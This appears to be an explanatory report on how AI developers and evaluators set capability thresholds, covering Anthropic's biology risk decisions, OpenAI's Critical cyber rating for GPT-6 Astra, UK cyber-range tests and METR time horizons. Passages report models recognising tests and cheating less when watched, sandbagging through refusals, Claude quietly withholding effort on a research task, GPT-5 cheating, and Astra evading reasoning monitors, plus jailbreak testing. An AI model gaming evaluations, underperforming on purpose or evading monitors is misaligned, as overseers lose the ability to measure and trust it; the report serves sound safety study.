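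Suppose, as an invented example, that a capability threshold corresponds to 80 points on some test, and that new models gain three points a month. Staff test every four months and need two months to prepare safeguards. If a model scores just below the warning level today, new models could be 12 points better by the next test and 18 points better by the time the safeguards are ready. If the test may also understate ability by five points, the warning level should be 23 points below the threshold, at 57.

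If progress doubles to six points a month, the required margin grows to 41 points and the warning has to come at 39. Testing every two months instead of every four would reduce the required margin to 29. A company that speeds up its research without testing more often therefore has less real margin, even if its written thresholds stay the same. OpenAI's 2023 rule of repeating tests at each doubling of effective computing power partly avoids this problem, because the tests come closer together when development speeds up.

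The average pace of improvement can also be a poor guide, because some models improve much faster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of improvement. A margin based on the average pace would have been far too small for that step.

The drawback of margins is false alarms. A warning at 39 on the invented test would go off for many harmless models, and staff may eventually stop taking it seriously. Something similar has happened with Anthropic's notable scores in biology. The company calls the RNA test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences, so passing it is no longer strong evidence of that ability. But Anthropic restricted the general public's access to Mythos 5.1's more advanced biology skills, despite its verdict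 on the higher threshold.

### Claude Opus 4: acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections for more dangerous models that was stronger than any its earlier models had. Anthropic said that, given the model's better test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make a weapon. It had not shown that the model could do so. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI, quotes the company's reasoning at the time: "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible."

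The safeguards included filters that checked conversations as they happened and monitoring afterwards. Anthropic's safeguards report also lists access controls, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, intelligence on possible attackers, and a procedure for responding quickly to new tricks. The company also strengthened its security against model theft.

Anthropic called its decision to release Opus 4 with added protections precautionary and provisional. Staff needed proof that the model was safe before they could leave the protections off, and the evidence did not provide it. If they had instead needed proof of danger to add protections, the same evidence would have led them to release the model without them.

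Nine months later, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, because the tests were too far removed from real weapons work. Settling the question required a laboratory study with novices.

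### Novices in the laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a small study of hands-on laboratory work that found no evidence of uplift. However, all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. If nearly all participants can finish a task without AI, the study has little room to show that AI helps.

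*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

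The participants received goals but no instructions. The five tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

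| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Time to success in growing cells | | | About six days sooner with AI |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

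The pooled estimate, from a statistical model that combines all five tasks, gives about an 86% chance that AI helps at all with a typical task and makes an effect larger than 2.6-fold unlikely. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, even if it did not help more of them finish.

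When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and its result therefore cannot rule out a doubling.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences that novices could not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to watch than to read about. But people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so using it more would probably not have been enough.

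These findings are evidence against treating a high exam score as proof that a novice could use a model to make a weapon, but they do not show that later models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because a determined group might have better tools and more practice. On the other hand, real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial included.

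People also disagree about how much uplift would be worrying. Mowshowitz is not troubled by a multiplier like 1.42, since AI will speed up almost all mental work. He worries about increases of tenfold or more, and most of all about people doing things they had no reasonable way to do before. His view is sensible if attackers are few and usually fail, but if many groups are already close to succeeding, even a modest multiplier could add a lot of harm.

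The trial's results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. More powerful models were available by then, a problem the company has complained about with laboratory trials in general. Such a trial is too slow to inform a release decision, and is more useful for checking whether the quick tests used for those decisions are a good guide to what people can do.

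### Anthropic's August 2026 verdict on biology

Anthropic's risk reports assess all its models together, along with their safeguards. In its August 2026 report, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic treats the lower weapons threshold as crossed. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty about the new ones. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible".

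Anthropic estimated the risk from new weapons by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely events. According to Mowshowitz, it gave each capable group a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that somebody then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for a single group. If there were ten such groups, the total risk would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range that Mowshowitz attributes to Anthropic.

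The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so whether the label "low" fits depends heavily on where in the range the true value lies. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and objects to treating 1 in 50 as the top of the range when the estimates are so uncertain. He still finds an overall rating of "low" reasonable for now.

Whether a model crosses the higher threshold depends partly on how the threshold is worded. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers develop new weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In June 2026, shortly after the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment"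 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which would arguably have put the model over the old threshold.

Anthropic reworded the threshold to name the obstacle that its staff consider most important, and it applied stricter biology safeguards to Mythos 5 than its verdict required. But rewording a threshold just as models approach it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the danger or the definition has changed.

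The August report also changed Anthropic's February rating from very low to low, because the staff who made it had not considered the platforms where contractors rated and tested the company's models. Anthropic's filters did not run on those platforms from May 2025, when it introduced the Opus 4 protections, until April 2026. The fault also switched off the logging of suspicious conversations, and no test of the model's abilities would have revealed it. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse.

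### When tests stop working

Tests most often fail through saturation. Once models score near the top, or far above any useful mark, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell which model is more capable. In the August report, Anthropic expressed less confidence than before in part of its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

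Evaluators respond by writing harder tasks, marking old ones differently, or relying more on human judgement. Anthropic, for example, now also compares the typical quality of a model's RNA designs, because the single best design no longer distinguished recent models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, criticises formal tests of the higher thresholds for becoming "largely vibe checks". Expert judgement can catch weaknesses that an exam misses, but relying on it makes verdicts slower to reach and harder to repeat. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card were concerned that Anthropic seemed to have added no new automated test for the higher biology threshold since May 2026.

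Models may also recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before a release. In an Anthropic experiment that Mowshowitz describes, researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high marks by any means, then gave it coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. It cheated significantly less when they presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the testers wanted it not to cheat. The same hint hardly affected the model before that training.

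A model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill may choose to do badly, which would lower its capability score, though it may also try just as hard or harder. Evaluators therefore try to make tests look like ordinary work and compare the results with how the model performs in monitored use inside the company. Anthropic also studies models' internal workings to help judge how far to trust its behavioural tests.

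A model can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without a hidden plan. If it has learned to refuse dangerous requests, it may refuse a biology test or make only a partial effort. Anthropic saw this when testing Mythos 5.1, and ran many of the tests on an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse. That version also occasionally refused or did poorly, but Anthropic believes this had no significant effect on its conclusions.

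Testing a version of the model that does not refuse may understate what the model can do. Experts saw poor scientific judgement in Mythos 5.1, and this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that the model could not replace a top specialist. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this poor judgement may be worse in the version that does not refuse. If removing the refusals made the model a worse scientist, the experts tested a weaker model than the one that a thief would steal or a skilled user would jailbreak.

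A model can score low because it held back effort, which is hard to spot when the work looks honest. Anthropic once asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. According to Mowshowitz's account, Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, when somebody read its notebook. Reading transcripts is therefore a basic check on any surprisingly low score. Testers can also train a version of the model to do the dangerous task as well as it can, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023. If its score rises sharply after little training, the original model was probably more capable than its score suggested.

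### The cost of a false alarm

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. How much evidence a developer should require depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

Suppose stronger safeguards cost $50 million in lost sales and delayed research, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, they prevent an expected $5 billion of damage. The safeguards are worth their cost once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1%. If they prevented only half as much damage, the figure would be 2%. In either case, a developer who waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would wait much too long. That could easily change if the harm were smaller or the safeguards cost more.

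Anthropic made this kind of trade when it released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew the filter would catch many harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the filter to allow more everyday questions about health and learning, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

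That sequence favours early caution, because a company can loosen a filter but cannot take back dangerous help it has already given. It also shows whom a false alarm harms, since most of the burden fell on doctors, students and biologists, who had no part in the decision.

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other developers and governments to act. It protected its own models because it could not rule out that they had crossed one, but it found that this uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

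## What did it take for a model's hacking skill to be rated Critical?

OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, for a few days and concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 the company said that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

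Its earlier models had reached High at most, and it had released the first of those only in February 2026.

### Two ways to reach the level

A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers do not know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in, and hardened software has extra protections against exploits. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

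- The exploit condition: without human intervention, the model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems in real use, and turn them into working exploits.
- The attack condition: given only a general goal, the model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

A model might be excellent at finding flaws in a browser but fail partway through a long intrusion into a company's network, because the two tasks require different skills.

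OpenAI's announcement did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its summary follows the exploit condition, describing a model that finds unknown flaws and exploits them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly weaker than "without human intervention", because a person could still step in occasionally.

### Evidence from benchmarks

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 already fixed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a short description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tested.

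This result covers only half of the exploit condition, because the model did not have to find the flaws. V8 also ran without the other protections of a complete browser. The scoring is generous too, since a model gets five attempts at each flaw and needs only one complete success for full credit. A score of 100% therefore does not mean that Astra succeeds every time. If all the flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 56% of single attempts would have about an even chance of a perfect score: (1 − 0.44^5)^41 ≈ 0.5.

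Astra may also have remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one. OpenAI said such contamination, meaning exposure to test material during training, may have inflated the score.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text in doing so. This is better evidence of skill, but the model still started from flaws that others had found.

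During the same test, however, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. That result included both halves of the exploit condition, but both flaws were in one piece of software, well short of "many" systems.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, had 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws in the challenges were zero-days, so memory can explain very little of that gap. The test shows that Astra can find new flaws, but OpenAI does not rely on this software to contain its models, so the test does not show that Astra can defeat the strongest defences.

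### Evidence from experts

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal but could not offer ideas or steer the research. They watched for safety problems and checked the results. Astra's targets included a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened against attack. It had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

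After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control. The flaw that allowed this is serious, though an attacker would first need a way into such an account.

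These results closely match the exploit condition, except that it requires success on "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. Both are important targets because so many people use them. OpenAI had to judge whether success on them, together with the benchmark results, showed a general ability.

An outside company, Irregular, found evidence both for and against that judgement. On its FrontierCyber test, which covers real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of them would let anyone read and change data in a widely used database without logging in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% for Astra and 14% for Sol on easy challenges, and 39% and 17% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges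 in the top difficulty category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The two sets of experts may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time. The model's successes in OpenAI's tests still count, but its failures in Irregular's tests raise doubt about breadth, because a model that breaks two hardened systems and fails on several others may not be able to break "many".

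There was less evidence on the attack condition. In another Irregular test, made up of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved six and averaged 27%. The results showed a large improvement in planning and recovering from mistakes, but did not establish whether Astra could carry out a complete attack on a well-defended organisation.

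OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the exploit condition was not quite met. It chose the more cautious reading, which was sensible given how much harm underestimating the model's hacking skill could do.

### What the verdict changed inside OpenAI

On August 7, before it was sure, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, including rules on isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model. It also extended its automated monitoring to every use of Astra in which the model could operate tools. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

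The company later added tests for misaligned behaviour. Staff could use a new version of Astra only after it passed these tests, and it went to a limited group first.

It is less clear how much the threshold contributed to the pause in training. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, OpenAI spent two weeks without running some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, citing both the break-in and the early results from Astra. It restarted that run on August 28, once new safety requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

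The break-in might well have forced a slowdown even if OpenAI had never defined a Critical level. The threshold clearly added a rule that applied to one particular model, and a reason to tell people about it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company had voluntarily informed the White House, and suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of hacking concerns.

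### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI requires a model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" residual risk before release. A Critical rating therefore raises the standard of protection a model needs but does not forbid its release.

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user might direct it, or the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. For malicious use, staff worked through three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

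Astra's own refusals are one layer of protection. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

The comparison probably makes the improvement look larger than it is, because OpenAI had used programs to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. Staff took half the prompts from an attacking program not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks.

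A 91.5% refusal rate would be weak protection by itself. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. But one unsafe answer is far from a completed attack, and the test left out other safeguards. In the public product, automated filters check conversations and can block answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps trying.

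OpenAI also tested the layers together. Previously reported jailbreaks led to no successful exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that did get the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. This result is encouraging because the firms, unlike ordinary attackers, could see which layer had blocked each attempt.

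The most powerful safeguard was probably the limit on who could use Astra's hacking skills. OpenAI kept advanced security work for a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The system card compares what Astra will do for each kind of user:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
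|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An ordinary user therefore got slightly less help with exploits from Astra than from the weaker model before it. This is the clearest reason OpenAI could rate the model Critical and still argue that the public version was safe enough to release. The argument depends on keeping attackers out of the vetted group and preventing theft of the model. OpenAI requires members of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security, because a criminal who took over a defender's account would get the level of help shown in the right-hand column.

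Restricting access also protects people only until someone offers similar skills without restrictions. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. That gap may not hold for the most recent advances, but it suggests that defenders should use the restricted period to prepare for wider access.

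None of these figures establishes how much protection is "sufficient". That would require an estimate of the remaining risk and a limit to compare it with, as in the hospital example. OpenAI's leaders accepted the safeguards on the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, even though Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

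### Britain's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute tests the skills in the attack condition more directly. It builds cyber ranges (simulated networks of computers and services) and measures how far a model gets on its own after gaining a first foothold. The older ranges contain a planned series of weaknesses that leads from the entry point to the goal.

| Range | What it simulates | Models that solved it |
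|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps to the goal | Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The later version of Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planned route to the goal | GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |

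In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to the AI Security Institute, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 solved the same range within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can approach a hacking threshold unintentionally by making a better programming assistant. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported the later Mythos results, including the first success on Cooling Tower.

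The institute also tracks progress through time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For hacking, the institute also uses a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut its estimate for the stricter version to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

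These estimates may be low because the institute limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it has found that recent models succeed more often with higher limits. On The Last Ones, it let some models use up to 100 million. The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, so the trend may not hold for attacks in general.

### The hardest network

Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, was meant to last longer than the earlier ranges. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it and expected it to hold for some time. They consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. They put the network's design through a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

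The AI Security Institute published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median cost was $168. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78).

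Nobody had planted a route in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. That makes it much better evidence for the attack condition than a range with a planned path, and the institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. No security team was watching the network, so the models did not need to avoid detection.

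A security team could make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a break-in takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing and stopping it at each one. Only about 11% of break-ins would then succeed (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Irregular's results suggest that Astra is weakest at avoiding detection. It did so only 52% of the time in Irregular's shorter tests, but succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks.

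Low costs would offset part of the defenders' advantage. At $168 a run and an 11% success rate, an attacker who tried one company after another would spend less than $1,600 on computing per success. A criminal gang could easily afford that if getting caught had no other consequences. So even if active defenders protected most of the companies attacked, the attacks might still be profitable.

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a "major step change" despite these limits. It also urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

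### Did the threshold work as intended?

The threshold led OpenAI to act on incomplete evidence, which is what an if-then commitment is for. Within a day of deciding that it could not rule out Critical, the company told the public and began pausing work that did not meet the new rules. It spent the following weeks on protections it might otherwise have postponed. The December results suggest that it was right to take the early signs seriously.

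But the warning came late, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, and Astra already had the skills in question by August. Until that summer, the company had not monitored all the training and internal use in which its models could operate tools. The first sign of a Critical model came only about six months after OpenAI's first High release, so a company that waits for one level before preparing for the next may have very little time.

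Outsiders also cannot judge how long the delay was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. It still declined to give one on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI released the model two days later, on the same day as the system card with the detailed evidence, so independent researchers had almost no chance to examine the case for release beforehand.

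OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating available, even though it stood to gain from that release. But the rating did not prevent a launch, and it also showed customers that the model was unusually capable, so it does not prove that OpenAI's commercial interests had no effect on the verdict. OpenAI had a much sharper conflict of interest when it decided that the safeguards were good enough, because deciding otherwise would have kept the product off the market. The British institute could not check that decision with its December test, which measured the models with their safeguards off.

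## When does faster progress itself become the warning?

OpenAI released its first model rated High for hacking about six months before the first signs of a Critical one appeared. That left little time to build protections, and faster research would have left less. Evaluators therefore track the pace of progress as well as each model's abilities. Their biggest worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because models would then reach every other threshold sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months.

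Faster research may produce dangerous abilities before the safeguards against them are ready. If a weapons ability is three years away at the old pace of research and defences take two years to build, the defenders have a year to spare. If research moves twice as fast, the ability arrives after 18 months, six months before the defences. If it moves twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second, the ability arrives after 15 months.

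AI can speed up defence too, since engineers can use the same agents to write filters and repair software. But some safeguards depend on work that better agents can't shorten much, such as passing a law or running a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. Like the hacking horizons from Britain's AI Security Institute, it uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as its unit.

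METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

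Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to find how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half.

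The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Setting P to 0.8 gives (*t*/*h*)^*b* = 0.25. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a *b* of 1, the 80% horizon is therefore two hours. The same agent would succeed at 32-hour tasks 20% of the time.

The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because both readings come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. In a note for METR on the 2025 paper's limitations, one of the paper's main authors warns that an agent's improvement at very long tasks can lower its 80% horizon. This happens because the better scores on those tasks flatten the whole curve.

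The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length may still succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

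The estimates are also rough. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a person would take. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours would be unreliable until it had harder tasks.

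### What a doubling every 3.6 months means

METR published results on harder tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

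Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year (12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 is about 10). The long-run trend in the 2025 paper was one doubling every six to seven months, which is a three- to fourfold increase a year.

That paper's extrapolation also put the first model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings, which at the current pace would take nine or ten months, until around September 2027.

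Such forecasts are sensitive to the doubling time. Horizons grew from one hour to 27 in the 20 months since March 2025, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months. That is about sevenfold growth a year, compared with tenfold at 3.6 months per doubling. METR changed its tasks during that period, so the two rates need not match exactly. Either rate is fast compared with the time it takes to gather the evidence evaluators would like to have. Nine months passed between the release of Claude Opus 4 and the results of the laboratory trial with novices, and at the faster rate, horizons grow more than fivefold in that time.

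### Why a long horizon does not prove danger

A short time horizon is reassuring because a model that usually fails at half-day tasks is unlikely to carry out a sabotage plan that would take an expert several months. A long horizon removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

METR treated the horizon this way when it assessed, before GPT-5's release in August 2025, whether that model or ones soon to follow posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours supported the case for safety only if the model had really tried. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), staff used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, concluded that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught it cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the measured abilities were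 not misleading.

A harder task isn't necessarily a more harmful one. Rebuilding a company's billing software might take a skilled person 27 hours, while a damaging attack on a poorly defended clinic might take two. Horizons also vary between fields. METR's follow-up work found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

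METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work and have clearer criteria for success. The people whose completion times set the human baseline were new to each problem, and an employee who already knew the software would often be faster. METR therefore compares its eight-hour tasks with what a new hire or outside contractor could do in a day.

A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. An agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time, because it fails in more complicated ways. To estimate the time saved, evaluators would have to record how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking the output and fixing it. Measuring the effect on research therefore requires evidence from inside an AI company.

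### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's capability threshold for this danger covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now. It expects models to be strongest there, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

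One of the two ways a model can cross the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, for example, a model that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify.

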